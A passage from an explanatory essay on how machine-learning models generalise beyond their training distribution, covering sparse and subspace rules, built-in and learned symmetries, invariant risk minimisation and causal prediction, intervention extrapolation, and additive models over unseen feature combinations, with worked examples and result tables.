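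After training, we can check whether p and q match on the features that h uses, since this requires only unlabelled inputs. The features that f uses are unknown, so the rest of the condition remains an assumption.

### Directions instead of features

Rules often depend on mixtures of features, and the first layer of a neural network also mixes its inputs. Aaronson and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to *subspace juntas*, rules of the form g(Wx), where W is a matrix with k rows. These rules depend on the input only through k weighted sums. Here A is the space spanned by the rows of both rules' matrices, and p and q must match after we project the inputs onto A.

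Counting the choices no longer works in the proof, because there are infinitely many matrices W. The VC dimension can be infinite even if g is a single fixed function. For example, let g(z) be 1 when the integer part of z is odd, and 0 otherwise. Place points at 2, 4, 8 and so on along one axis, and choose a direction w of length 1 whose component along that axis is a binary fraction with the desired labels as its digits. Multiplying the fraction by 2ⁱ moves the i-th digit into the units place, so g returns that label. The rules g(w · x) can therefore label any number of points in any way.

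This cannot happen if g combines t polynomial inequalities of degree at most ℓ, a form that includes ReLU networks. The VC dimension is then at most

2(kn + t · C(k+ℓ, ℓ)) · log(12t(ℓ+1)),

where C(k+ℓ, ℓ) is the number of ways to choose ℓ items from k + ℓ. This grows in proportion to n rather than log n. The growth is unavoidable, because halfspaces have k = 1 and a VC dimension of n + 1.

Allowing any direction, rather than only the original features, also admits rules that fit the training data but fail on new inputs. The rule "1 if x₁ − x₂ ≥ ½" uses a single direction, so the class includes it even when k = 1. If x₂ is always 0 in training, this rule fits the target x₁ perfectly, but it outputs 0 for every test input with x₂ = 1. Sparsity in the original features would have excluded it. The theorem still holds, because p and q do not match on the plane that the two rules' directions span,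 but it no longer helps to choose between the two rules.

### Noisy labels and a test on census data

When some labels are wrong, usually no rule in the class fits the data exactly. Let *opt* be the lowest risk that any rule in the class achieves under p, let λ be the joint error from the domain-adaptation bounds, and let r be a lower bound on the weight ratio on A, where f is now the rule that achieves λ. The rule with the lowest training error then satisfies

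R(h; q) ≤ (opt + λ)/r + ε.

The number of examples now grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. If 5 per cent of labels are wrong at random in both domains and r = 1, then opt is 5 per cent and λ is 10 per cent. The bound is 15 per cent plus ε, about three times the unavoidable error from the noise.

Aaronson and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on 81,451 Californians from the 2024 American Community Survey to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and tested it on 58,797 Texans. The data had 711 columns, of which only 287 came from the features normally used for this task. They penalised the absolute size of the weights, which set many of them to zero, and varied the strength of the penalty. Accuracy here is the average of the percentage accuracies on the two classes.

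| Columns used | California, held-out people | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5 | 81.7 |
| 64 | 87.2 | 86.5 |
| 102 | 87.5 | 86.8 |
| 449 | 87.7 | 86.2 |
| 702 | 87.6 | 77.3 |

The models with 102 and 702 columns perform almost equally well on the Californian data, but they differ by more than nine points in Texas. Beyond about 100 columns, the models began to use features whose distributions differed more between the states. The theorem would lead us to expect this pattern, but the result doesn't test the theorem, because the researchers compared the distribution of each column separately, not jointly, and nobody knows which features the true rule uses. A stronger penalty also shrinks the weights that remain, which may account for some of the benefit.

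### Who chooses the features?

Sparsity depends on how we describe the input. Suppose the features are u = x₁ ⊕ x₂ and x₂ instead of x₁ and x₂. The target x₁ is now u ⊕ x₂, which needs two features, while the wrong rule x₁ ⊕ x₂ is now u, which needs one. A learner that prefers sparse rules will therefore choose the wrong rule. This is another form of Goodman's "grue" objection, and the theorem cannot resolve it because the list of features is one of its assumptions.

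Aaronson and colleagues reply that experience always comes through distinguished features, such as visual and auditory channels, and that Occam's razor applies to those. For cases where the coordinates are arbitrary, they offer subspace juntas, which do not depend on the choice of axes. These handle rotations and other linear changes of coordinates, but not u, because x₁ ⊕ x₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ contains a product. The appeal to distinguished features is convincing for a stray pixel or a census column, but less so for a bird's body, which does not correspond to any small set of pixels. The sparsity argument applies to Waterbirds only after something else has extracted the body and the background from the picture.

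### What a symmetry determines

A rule that ignores a feature has a symmetry, because changing that feature doesn't change the answer. Under a sparsity assumption, the learner has to discover which features to ignore, whereas under a symmetry assumption the designer specifies the transformations in advance.

A *group* is a set of transformations that we can combine and undo, and the *orbit* of an input is the set of all its transformed copies. If the target is invariant under the group, one labelled example determines the answer for every input in its orbit. If the target is equivariant, the answer for each of those inputs is the example's label with the corresponding change applied.

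Invariance does not determine the target on an orbit that contains no training inputs. Two invariant targets can agree on every orbit that the training data reach and disagree on all the others, so the two-function argument applies again. The lower bound on the average risk is now half the probability of the unreached orbits, instead of half of q(U). A small exception is that equivariance can constrain the target without any data at inputs that a transformation leaves fixed. For example, f(−x) = −f(x) forces f(0) = 0.

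In a majority vote of three voters, flipping all the votes flips the result, so Maj(−x) = −Maj(x). Suppose again that voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in training, so the patterns (−1, −1, +1) and (−1, −1, −1) are missing. Their flipped copies, (+1, +1, −1) and (+1, +1, +1), are both in the training data with the answer +1, so by symmetry the answer for both missing patterns is −1. The earlier formula for the interpolators gives the same result. A function that changes sign when all the bits flip has only monomials of odd degree, so r = t = 0, and the only interpolator left is the majority rule, which none of the networks in the earlier experiments found.

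If we now withhold the four patterns in which voters 1 and 2 disagree, the flipped copy of each is also withheld, so the symmetry only relates the withheld answers to each other in pairs. This reduces the possible labellings from 16 to 4 but does not determine any single answer. Adding the assumption that the voters are interchangeable determines all four answers, because each withheld pattern is a reordering of a seen one.

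The symmetry has to constrain training. If we instead symmetrise the minimum-degree interpolator h from the original example after training, as (h(x) − h(−x))/2, its output for the seen pattern (+1, +1, −1) changes from the correct +1 to 0.

### Shifted images and rotated shapes

Convolutional networks have shift symmetry built into their architecture. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position, so shifting the image shifts the layer's output by the same amount. This property is called equivariance. If the network then averages each filter's output over all positions, its prediction is invariant to shifts.

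Without that final average, a convolutional network can fail to generalise to unseen shifts. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, compared two infinitely wide convolutional networks on handwritten digits shifted sideways, with pixels that leave one edge re-entering at the other. Each network had to label a digit at a shift missing from that digit's training images. The network with the average had zero error, to numerical precision. The other network had an ordinary fully connected last layer, which can treat each position differently, and did not generalise well.

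A three-dimensional shape can be represented as a *point cloud*, a list of points on the object's surface. Rotating the object changes the points' coordinates but not the distances between them. A network that receives only the distances therefore gives the same answer for a chair in any orientation, even if every training chair was upright. If the output is itself a direction, such as the direction of a force, the network should be equivariant instead, so that the predicted direction rotates with the object.

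Distances also stay the same when we reflect an object in a mirror. A network that receives only distances therefore gives the same output for a left glove and a right one, so this design may impose a larger symmetry than the designer intended.

### Can a network learn a symmetry from some classes and apply it to others?

A designer may not know the symmetry in advance. Perin and Deny tested whether a network that sees nine digits in every orientation can learn that orientation is irrelevant and apply this to the tenth. They rotated images of handwritten digits in equal steps around the full circle and removed the upright images of one digit from the training data. With eight orientations, a multilayer perceptron, a convolutional network and a transformer all classified the missing images much less accurately than ordinary test images. Accuracy on the missing images improved with more orientations,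 and so smaller steps between them, but not with training for more than a thousand passes through the data.

Their explanation uses the NTK regime, in which the network's prediction depends on a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. Take N rotations of one digit, labelled +1, and N of another, labelled −1, and arrange them alternately in a circle. Suppose the similarity of two images depends only on how many places apart they are. The eigenvectors of the similarity matrix are then waves around the circle, and the alternating labels are the fastest wave, with eigenvalue λ_N. If we leave one image out, the error in predicting its label is

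(1/λ_N) / (average of 1/λ over all the waves).

This follows from a standard leave-one-out formula for kernel regression, which divides an entry of K⁻¹y by the matching diagonal entry of K⁻¹. Here K is the similarity matrix and y is the list of labels.

The error is small if the two digits look very different, which makes λ_N large, or if neighbouring rotations look alike, which makes many of the other eigenvalues tiny and the average large. Both conditions concern similarity between individual images. Having seen the other digit in every orientation does not otherwise help. For the convolutional network that averages over positions, all shifted copies of a digit are equally similar, so some eigenvalues are zero, the average is infinite, and the error vanishes.

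Real digits do not alternate so neatly, so Perin and Deny averaged the similarity matrix to give it the required form. The formula still tracked the exact error well for most of the networks they tested. They concluded that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning symmetries that their architecture lacks, but did not rule out that networks whose features change substantially during training might learn some. In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) had found a related failure in data with a few large classes and many small ones, where networks were much less invariant on the small classes to changes such as lighting, even after rebalancing.

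Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021) provide evidence on the other side in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*. They trained networks to identify 50 individual objects, such as particular aeroplanes, from 200,000 images. Between 10 and 40 of the objects appeared in all orientations and the rest in a narrow set. Accuracy on the unseen orientations rose with the number of fully seen objects, although the total number of images stayed the same, so something did carry over from one object to another. This happened even between categories, from aeroplanes to abstract shapes made of blocks.

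The networks fell well short of learning that orientation is irrelevant. They improved mainly on orientations that amount to rotating a familiar view within the picture plane. Views that reveal a different side of the object mostly remained hard. Cooper and colleagues could predict which orientations would work, with a correlation above 0.8, from closeness to a seen view, rotation within the picture plane, and similarity of outline. The networks still did better than we would expect from Perin and Deny's theory, perhaps because they saw many fully rotated objects and learned features that those objects shared with the others.

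### Learning the transformation itself

More recent work gives the network explicit examples of the transformation. Dinh and Deny (2026), in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, trained a model to encode a digit as 70 numbers, together with a matrix that represents one step of rotation or shift. During training, the model received the number of steps each image had been rotated or shifted and applied the inverse matrix that many times, so that different views of a digit would get the same code. The training data covered rotations of up to 72 degrees and shifts of up to 4 pixels. This table shows accuracy in per cent, with horizontal shifts on the right.

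| Model | Upright | Turned 180° | Unshifted | Shifted 14 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No matrix | 77.3 | 25.6 | 89.5 | 28.3 |
| Learned matrix, number of steps given | 96.1 | 95.7 | 95.6 | 83.7 |
| Learned matrix, number of steps inferred | 85.4 | 86.7 | 92.2 | 71.7 |

The method extrapolates because a half turn is five steps of 36 degrees, and the model has learned what one step does. The method therefore assumes that unseen transformations are repetitions of seen ones. The researchers also pushed the matrix to return to its starting point after 70 steps. They describe this constraint as weak because it was not tailored to the true period, but 70 is a multiple of both true periods (10 for rotations and 14 for shifts), so the true transformations satisfy it exactly. The method has not yet been shown to work on large, realistic datasets.

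On arithmetic tasks, researchers can compare the symmetries a model has learned with the task's full symmetry group. For instance, the sum of a and b modulo a prime p stays the same if we swap a and b, or add 1 to a and subtract 1 from b. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) describes a kernel method that adapts its features to the data. When its initial features respected a single reflection, such as a swap, the method memorised the training sums, generalised only to their reflected copies, and never learned the other symmetries.

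*Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) found that neural networks trained on algorithmic tasks reached perfect test accuracy once a measure of symmetry violation fell below a threshold. Some association is inevitable, because a network that is right everywhere must respect the task's symmetry in its outputs. It is more informative that the measure, taken at a given point in training, separated runs that would eventually succeed from those that would not. These networks learned a symmetry from data, in tasks where the symmetry accounts for much of the rule.

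### When the symmetry is wrong

A 6 turned upside down is a 9. A classifier that is invariant to rotation must give both the same label, so if all ten digits are equally common and the 9s are exact upside-down copies of the 6s, it mislabels at least 10 per cent of the digits. Dinh and Deny removed the 9s from their data for this reason. This does not remove every difficulty, because an upside-down 4 can look more like a 6 than like another 4, as Perin and Deny point out.

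Training data can expose a false symmetry only if they include two inputs from the same orbit with conflicting labels. For example, the training patterns (+1, −1, −1) and (−1, +1, +1) refute the assumption that flipping all the votes leaves the majority unchanged, because they are flipped copies with opposite answers. If voters 1 and 2 had both voted +1 in every training example, the data would not contradict the assumption, and it would give the wrong answer for the flipped copy of every training example.

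Assuming invariance only to small rotations, say of 10 degrees, doesn't solve the problem with 6 and 9 if the invariance is exact, because eighteen such rotations turn a 6 into a 9 without changing the label. The invariance has to be approximate or stop at some angle. One way to achieve this is to train a network on copies of each digit rotated by up to a chosen limit, which leaves it free to change its answer somewhere between the 6 and the 9.

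## Can several training environments reveal what will hold in a new one?

A designer has to assume sparsity or symmetry in advance, but data collected under several conditions can supply some knowledge of structure by showing which relations change with the conditions. Suppose that 80 per cent of the cows photographed in one country stand on green pasture, and 90 per cent in another. The link between cows and green backgrounds varies, so we have little reason to rely on it in a third country, whereas the link between cows and their shape is the same in both. Each data source is an *environment* if the learner knows which examples came from it. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) give this example in *Invariant Risk Minimization* and point out that the common practice of shuffling all the data together destroys the information about how relations vary between sources.

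Here, "invariant" describes a relation between features and labels that is the same in every environment. The word had a different meaning in the discussion of symmetry.

### Testing every set of variables

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the idea into a statistical procedure. Let Y be the quantity to predict and X₁, …, X_p the measured variables. They assume that some set S* of these variables satisfies

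Y = μ + Σ γ_j X_j + ε, with the sum over j in S*,

in every environment. The coefficients and the distribution of the error ε stay the same, and ε is independent of the variables in S*. In a linear causal model, the direct causes of Y form such a set, provided that nothing intervenes on Y itself. The environments may otherwise differ in any way, and the researcher need not know why they differ.

*Invariant causal prediction* (ICP) tests, for every subset of the variables, whether a regression of Y on that subset has the same coefficients and error distribution in all environments. It returns the variables common to all the subsets that pass. In data from gene-knockout experiments, for example, the activity of one gene varied more after interventions on other genes than without them, so the empty set failed. When the regression included the activity of a second gene, the difference was no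 longer significant, so the set containing only that gene passed.

If each test wrongly rejects a valid set at most 5 per cent of the time, S* passes with a probability of at least 95 per cent. Whenever it passes, every variable that ICP returns must be in S*, which proves the guarantee. The guarantee also holds if ICP returns no variables. It should return none when there is only one environment, because the empty set is then invariant. With unlimited data, adding environments can enlarge but never shrink the set of variables that ICP identifies.

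The number of subsets doubles with each additional variable. The measured variables must also include a stable set, and individual pixels are unlikely to provide one.

### One classifier that is optimal everywhere

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) learns the features instead of selecting them. Arjovsky and colleagues split the predictor into a representation Φ, which computes features from the input, and a classifier w, which predicts from those features. With R_e for the risk in environment e, the objective is to

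minimise Σ R_e(w ∘ Φ) over the training environments, subject to w being the best classifier on top of Φ in each of them.

If a feature's relation to the label varies across environments, it would usually need a different w in each one, so the constraint should force Φ to drop that feature.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" gives an example in which X₁ has variance s, Y is X₁ plus noise of variance s, and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. The two environments have s = 10 and s = 20. The best regression on both variables gives X₂ a coefficient of s/(s + 1), which is 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. The best regression on X₁ alone has a coefficient of 1 in both. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) relies mostly on X₂, so it fails badly if a new environment changes how X₂ arises. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) would reject even X₁, because the variance of the errors differs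 between environments. The paper's own method, IRM, accepts X₁ because its best coefficient is the same in both environments.

The constraint contains a separate minimisation for every environment, which makes it hard to optimise. The practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ be the whole predictor, multiplies its output by a dummy number w, and minimises

Σ [R_e(Φ) + λ · (derivative of R_e(w · Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²].

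The derivative is zero if scaling all predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the risk in that environment. For Φ = aX₁ + bX₂ and squared error, this happens when

s · (a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b² = 0.

A single value of s leaves a curve of solutions. With two values, the expression in brackets and b² must both be zero, so b = 0 and a is 0 or 1. The solution a = 0 predicts 0 for every input and has high risk, so the objective selects a = 1, which uses only X₁.

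Two environments are enough here, but Arjovsky and colleagues' general theorem for linear representations requires many more. If the input has d dimensions and Φ keeps r independent combinations of them, the theorem requires about d − r + d/r sufficiently varied environments, which is 100 when d = 100 and r = 10. They had no corresponding theorem for non-linear representations.

### Coloured digits

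"Invariant Risk Minimization" tests a non-linear case on handwritten digits. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for 5 to 9, but a random quarter of the labels are wrong. Each digit is red or green. The colour matches the label 80 per cent of the time in one training environment and 90 per cent in the other, but only 10 per cent of the time at test. A network that uses only shape can reach at most 75 per cent accuracy, so colour is the better cue in training. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

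| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on grey digits | 73.5 | 73.0 |

IRM came close to the network that never saw colour, without anyone telling it that colour was the misleading feature.

This experiment doesn't test inputs from an unseen region, because the training data include digits of every shape in both colours. It isn't covariate shift either, because the probability that a red 7 has the label 1 is 92 or 96 per cent in the training environments and 25 per cent at test. Only the relation between shape and label stays fixed. The result is therefore evidence that IRM can find a stable relation, but not that the relation extends to new inputs.

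Even this success did not carry over to some similar tests. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) used a different set of coloured digits, with two colours for each label. IRM did no better than ERM with either of two ways of defining the environments, although training on grey digits worked perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) also tested the reverse case, in which colour is the stable cue and shape varies, and IRMv1's failures were clearest there. It concludes that IRMv1's practical penalty can miss natural invariances and do worse than ERM.

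### When misleading features outnumber environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed the method's objective, assuming unlimited data from each environment. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1. Some hidden features have an average of y · μ_c, with the same μ_c in every environment. Another d_e hidden features, the misleading ones, have an average of y · μ_e, where μ_e differs between environments. The learner sees a function of all the hidden features and could in principle recover them from it.

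If that function and Φ are linear, the IRM objective has the right solution if and only if the number of environments E is greater than d_e. For example, IRM can fail with two environments and two misleading features. Suppose each feature has variance 1, and their averages are (2, 1) · y in one environment and (1, 2) · y in the other. Each feature's relation to the label changes between environments, but their sum averages 3y in both. A classifier that uses the sum therefore satisfies IRM's constraint, and it has a lower risk than one that ignores the misleading features, so IRM selects it. In a new environment with averages of (−2, −1) · y, the sum averages −3y and points to the wrong label.

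In general, the learner needs a direction in which all E environments look alike. This gives E equations in d_e unknowns, which have a solution if the averages are linearly independent and E is at most d_e. A third environment would normally rule out the sum in the example. Rosenfeld and colleagues also proved that when E is at most d_e, a predictor that uses only misleading features can satisfy the constraint and beat the correct predictor in every training environment where those features are informative enough. They expect image data to have far more misleading features than training environments.

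### Far from every training environment

For non-linear representations, more environments help only if they come close to covering the possible environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues show this by constructing a predictor from balls centred on the average of the misleading features for each label in each training environment. The predictor uses only the stable features when an input's misleading features fall inside one of these balls, and otherwise uses all the features, as ERM does.

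With 100 misleading features of variance 1, two training environments and balls of radius 14, the bound implies that fewer than 10 training inputs in a million fall outside the balls. The IRMv1 penalty is on the order of the square of that fraction, so it is practically zero. In a test environment whose averages lie at least 34 units from all the training averages, about 98 per cent of inputs fall outside the balls, where the predictor is identical to ERM. If the misleading features also reverse their relation to the label strongly enough, the predictor is wrong on more than 95 per cent of the test inputs.

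The two-function argument applies here too, even though the environments are labelled. The bad predictor has an odd shape, and the theorem does not show that training would find it. But the IRM objective has almost the same value for the bad predictor as for the correct one, so if a network avoids the bad one, that is due to the network's inductive bias or a restriction on Φ.

### ERM in a repeated game

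In *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (2021), Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski asked whether any method could improve on ERM if new environments are combinations of the old ones. *Interpolation* means that the test distribution is a mixture of the training distributions, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. *Extrapolation*, as defined in the work on risk extrapolation (REx), allows weights as low as −α that still sum to 1.

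In the coloured digits, colour matches the label between 80 and 90 per cent of the time in any mixture of the training environments. Reaching the test environment's 10 per cent takes a weight of 8 on the 80 per cent environment and −7 on the 90 per cent one. But this kind of extrapolation cannot reach an input that had zero probability in every training environment, whatever the weights, because a weighted sum of zeros is zero.

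The analysis uses a game with T rounds. In each round, the learner picks a predictor, an adversary picks the weights, and the learner incurs the resulting risk. The learner's *regret* is its total risk minus that of the best single predictor in hindsight. The risks in the original environments are strongly convex functions of the parameters (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum), so the analysis does not cover ordinary neural networks.

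For interpolation, an adversary can force regret that grows like log T on any learner. ERM on all the environments seen so far achieves this rate, so it is *minimax-optimal*, meaning that no strategy can guarantee a better rate. Extrapolation is harder because subtracting one convex function from another can leave a function with several minima. An adversary that reacts to the learner can then force regret proportional to T. If the adversary has to fix its choices in advance, the best rate a learner can guarantee is √T. ERM with random noise added to its objective achieves this if it can solve the non-convex minimisation problems. Even making the average regret shrink towards zero is NP-hard in this setting, so probably no efficient algorithm can guarantee it.

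These results are weaker support for ERM than they may appear. The learner can retrain after every test environment, which a deployed classifier often cannot do. Low regret also means only that the learner does nearly as well as the best single predictor, which may be poor. The theorems show that no method can achieve a better worst-case rate without further assumptions. This is consistent with the benchmark comparison that Rosenfeld and colleagues cite, in which no specialised method beat ERM on average.

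### When interventions push inputs out of range

Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, do consider inputs outside the training support. Suppose X is the amount of fertiliser on a field and Y is the yield. Soil quality, which nobody measured, affects both. In their model,

Y = f(X) + noise,

where f is the causal effect of X and the noise may depend on the hidden variable. An *intervention* on X changes how X gets its value but leaves this equation alone. For example, a lottery could assign the amounts of fertiliser, which would remove the influence of the soil on X. The aim is a low worst-case risk over a set of interventions. If at least one of them removes the hidden influence, as the lottery does, f itself is a best predictor in this sense.

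Extrapolation then depends on two conditions. The training distribution must determine f on the support of X, and any two candidate functions that agree on the support must agree everywhere. Linear functions satisfy the second condition, as do smooth functions that extend linearly beyond the support. Under both conditions, the learner can generalise to arbitrarily strong interventions, provided that either all of them preserve the hidden variable's contribution to X or at least one removes it.

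If every continuous function is a candidate, the two-function argument rules out generalisation beyond the support. Some generalisation is possible if no candidate has a slope steeper than K, because two candidates that agree on the support can then differ by at most 2Kδ at a distance δ from it. For interventions that remove the hidden influence, the excess worst-case risk is therefore at most 4K²δ².

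Interventions can also act on X indirectly. Suppose farmers receive vouchers of different sizes, and a new programme offers larger ones than any in the training data. Even if f is linear, the training data do not determine how much fertiliser the farmers will use under the new programme. Christiansen and colleagues prove that if this amount can depend on voucher size through any continuous function, and a hidden variable affects both X and Y, any predictor other than f can have arbitrarily large error.

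NILE uses a variable like the voucher to estimate f within the training range, then extends it in a straight line beyond that range. A ReLU network often extrapolates in a straight line by default, but in NILE this is an explicit assumption about f.

### Unseen actions on hidden variables

An action outside the training range need not produce hidden states outside it. Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, build on this. Let A be the doses of several drugs, Z the hidden state of some cells, X a microscope image of them, and Y their growth. The model is

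Z = M · A + V, X = g(Z), Y = ℓ(Z) + U,

where M is an unknown matrix, and V and U are noise terms that may depend on each other but not on A. The task is to predict the average Y for a dose a* outside the training range. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that regressing Y on A cannot do this in general, even with unlimited data. If Z were observable, the following steps could:

1. Regress Z on A to find M, and compute V = Z − M · A for each example.
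2. Fit Y as a sum ℓ(Z) + λ(V), in which λ(V) absorbs the influence of hidden causes.
3. Average ℓ(M · a* + V) over the distribution of V.

The third step relies on the assumption that V can take any value. Every state Z can then occur in training, so the data determine ℓ everywhere, however nonlinear it is. Only the linear effect of A on Z has to hold beyond the training range.

This may take a great deal of data. Suppose the state is Z = A + V, where the dose A lies between 0 and 1 in training and V is standard normal. At a dose of 3, half of the states lie above 3, compared with at most 2.3 per cent in training. At a dose of 10, half lie above 10, while in training the probability of exceeding 10 is at most about 10⁻¹⁹. Z has the same support in training and at the new doses, but the ratio of its new density to its training density is unbounded, so a guarantee that assumes unlimited data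 may be of no use for distant doses.

Since Z is hidden, the method must recover it from X. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses X into a short code and reconstructs it, and requires the average code to be a linear function of A. Under the model's assumptions, the code then equals Z up to a linear transformation and a shift, which is enough for the three steps. In simulations, the method successfully predicted the effects of unseen actions. The theory requires at least as many action variables as hidden ones, and images without noise. *Learning Treatment Representations for Downstream Instrumental Variable Regression* (2025) presents a related method that allows noisy observations.

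Recovering hidden variables is not always enough to predict the effects of interventions on them. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) gives a counterexample with two variables, one of which causes the other. The data identify the causal model up to order and scale, but the model is not valid for the interventions used to identify it. Saengkyongam and colleagues avoid this problem by predicting only the effects of A, because they regard direct interventions on hidden variables as ill-defined.

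Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, give a more general criterion for extrapolating to unseen conditions. They describe each condition a, such as a drug, by how it changes the log-probability of each hidden state c relative to a baseline a₀:

log p(c | a) − log p(c | a₀).

If two models agree on all the observed conditions, some relabelling of the hidden states turns one model's log-ratios into the other's. They also agree on an unseen condition exactly when the same relabelling matches their log-ratios there, so a model class must guarantee this match to support extrapolation. For example, a model class might require the log-ratio for two drugs taken together to equal the sum of their separate log-ratios, up to a constant. Data on the baseline and on each drug alone then determine the prediction for the combination. Yi and colleagues use this criterion to recover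 earlier results on unseen perturbations. They too assume that every condition gives positive probability density to the same hidden states, so their result does not cover conditions that produce new hidden states.

### One unlabelled picture from outside the support

*Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) allows some hidden variables to leave their training range. The learner has one labelled training distribution and a single unlabelled test picture. Under the paper's *minimal change* assumption, a picture is a smooth, invertible function of two groups of hidden variables, c and s, and only c determines the label. The test picture has a value of c that occurred in training and a value of s that did not. In a picture of a cow on the moon, c describes the cow and s describes the background.

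The guarantee depends on how much of the picture s affects. If s can change every pixel, as a camera angle does, c must take finitely many values and s can move only a limited distance beyond the training range. Let D be the smallest distance between pictures with the right c and pictures with any other c, measured at the edge of the training range, and let J be the fastest rate at which pictures change with the hidden variables. Then s can move up to D/(2J), which changes the picture by at most D/2. If D is 10 and a picture changes by up to 2 units per degree of camera angle, the theorem covers angles up to 2.5 degrees beyond the training range. The learner must choose the explanation of the picture that moves s the least.

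s can shift by any amount if it affects only a few pixels, or none of those that c affects. The pixels that s leaves unchanged must identify c on their own and depend on each other strongly enough for the learner to recognise that they belong together. A corruption that removes the top stroke of a 7 violates the first requirement, because what remains could be a 1.

Kong and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic data with two classes, using 50 test points at each distance. Their method was 69 to 78 per cent accurate, compared with 45 to 59 per cent for a model trained only on the source data. This is a clear advantage, but well below the perfect identification in the theorems. When s affected all dimensions, accuracy was 69 per cent at distance 18 and 72 per cent at distance 30. With so few test points, these results neither confirm nor refute the predicted role of distance.

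They also adapted an image classifier to corrupted photographs at test time. They started from an existing method that trains the network to reconstruct hidden parts of the test picture, and added steps that increase the network's confidence in its predicted label, as a practical substitute for matching c to a value from training. On 100 classes of ImageNet pictures, accuracy was 50.3 per cent without adaptation, 59.1 per cent with reconstruction alone, and 65.1 per cent with two of the added steps. On the full set of classes, the additions helped with 12 of 15 kinds of corruption but lowered accuracy from 41.9 to 32.4 per cent for motion blur and from 45.9 to 35.4 per cent for zoom blur. Both kinds of blur affect the whole picture, and in that case the theory limits how far s may move.

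## When do seen combinations determine unseen ones?

The missing waterbirds on land are an unseen combination of seen components. Whether the training data determine the right answers for such combinations depends on how the components combine. The easiest case is an *additive function*, which sums a separate term for each component.

### Filling in a grid

Suppose the input has two components, a and b, and the target function is f(a, b) = u(a) + v(b), where u and v are unknown. Changing a to a′ then changes f by u(a′) − u(a), whatever b is. The change is the same at b′ as at b, so

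f(a′, b′) = f(a, b′) + f(a′, b) − f(a, b).

If a score is the sum of one term for the bird and one for the background, the scores of three bird-background combinations determine the fourth. Suppose waterbirds score +1 and landbirds score −1. To get the score for a waterbird on land, we add the scores for a landbird on land and a waterbird on water, then subtract the score for a landbird on water. This gives −1 + 1 − (−1) = +1, which is correct.

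On a three-by-three grid, five cells can determine all nine. Below, the numbers without brackets are training data, and those in brackets follow from the rule.

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| a₂ | 4 | (7) | (11) |
| a₃ | 7 | (10) | (14) |

This takes at least five cells. The function has six terms, but adding a constant to every u and subtracting it from every v leaves f unchanged, so it has only five free numbers.

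Suppose that the training data contain only the three diagonal cells, (a₁, b₁), (a₂, b₂) and (a₃, b₃). Every component value still occurs, but the diagonal determines no other cell. We can add any number cᵢ to u(aᵢ) and subtract it from v(bᵢ) without changing the diagonal, and this changes the cell (aᵢ, bⱼ) by cᵢ − cⱼ, which can be any number when i ≠ j. The number of training cells doesn't settle whether the others are determined either. The four cells in the top-left corner and the one at the bottom right make five, and they determine none of the remaining four.

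We can state the general condition for two components using a graph with a dot for each row and each column, and a line joining a row to a column if the training data include the cell where they meet. The data determine a cell exactly when a path connects its row to its column. We find the cell's value by adding the cells along the path with alternating signs. For example, the path a₃, b₁, a₁, b₂ gives f(a₃, b₂) = 7 − 2 + 5 = 10. If no path exists, we can repeat the trick from the diagonal, adding a constant to the u terms in one connected group and subtracting it from the v terms in the same group.

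Predictions from longer paths are noisier. If each cell's value has an independent error with variance σ², a prediction from a path of L cells has variance Lσ². The basic rectangle uses three cells, so its prediction has variance 3σ².

The fraction of combinations that must be seen shrinks as the number of components grows. With m components that take d values each, there are dᵐ combinations, but m(d − 1) + 1 well-chosen ones determine the rest. Mahajan and colleagues proved that 2cd(m + 1 + ln d) combinations drawn at random determine all the others with a probability of at least 1 − 1/c. For example, six components with ten values each have a million combinations. The minimum needed is 55, and about 3,700 random draws are enough with a probability of at least 95 per cent.

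### Components that vary together

With real training data, fits are approximate and cells are unevenly filled. Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, proved a guarantee that allows for this. It covers models that are sums of arbitrary functions, each applied to its own subset of the features. The distribution of each subset can shift only slightly between training and test, but the joint distribution can shift much more, whereas the theorem on sparse rules required the relevant features to match jointly. The covariance matrix of the features must also be *well-conditioned*, which rules out features that are nearly copies or weighted sums of one another.

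A simplified version with two components shows why this matters. Let h be the difference between the learned function and the target, and write it as c + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂), where h₁ and h₂ average zero. Let ρ be the highest correlation in training between any function of x₁ and any function of x₂. For Gaussian features, ρ is the size of the ordinary correlation. If V is the sum of the variances of h₁ and h₂, the mean of h² is at least c² + (1 − ρ)V in training. At test time it is at most c² + 2V, provided that each component keeps its own distribution. Therefore

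test error ≤ 2/(1 − ρ) × training error,

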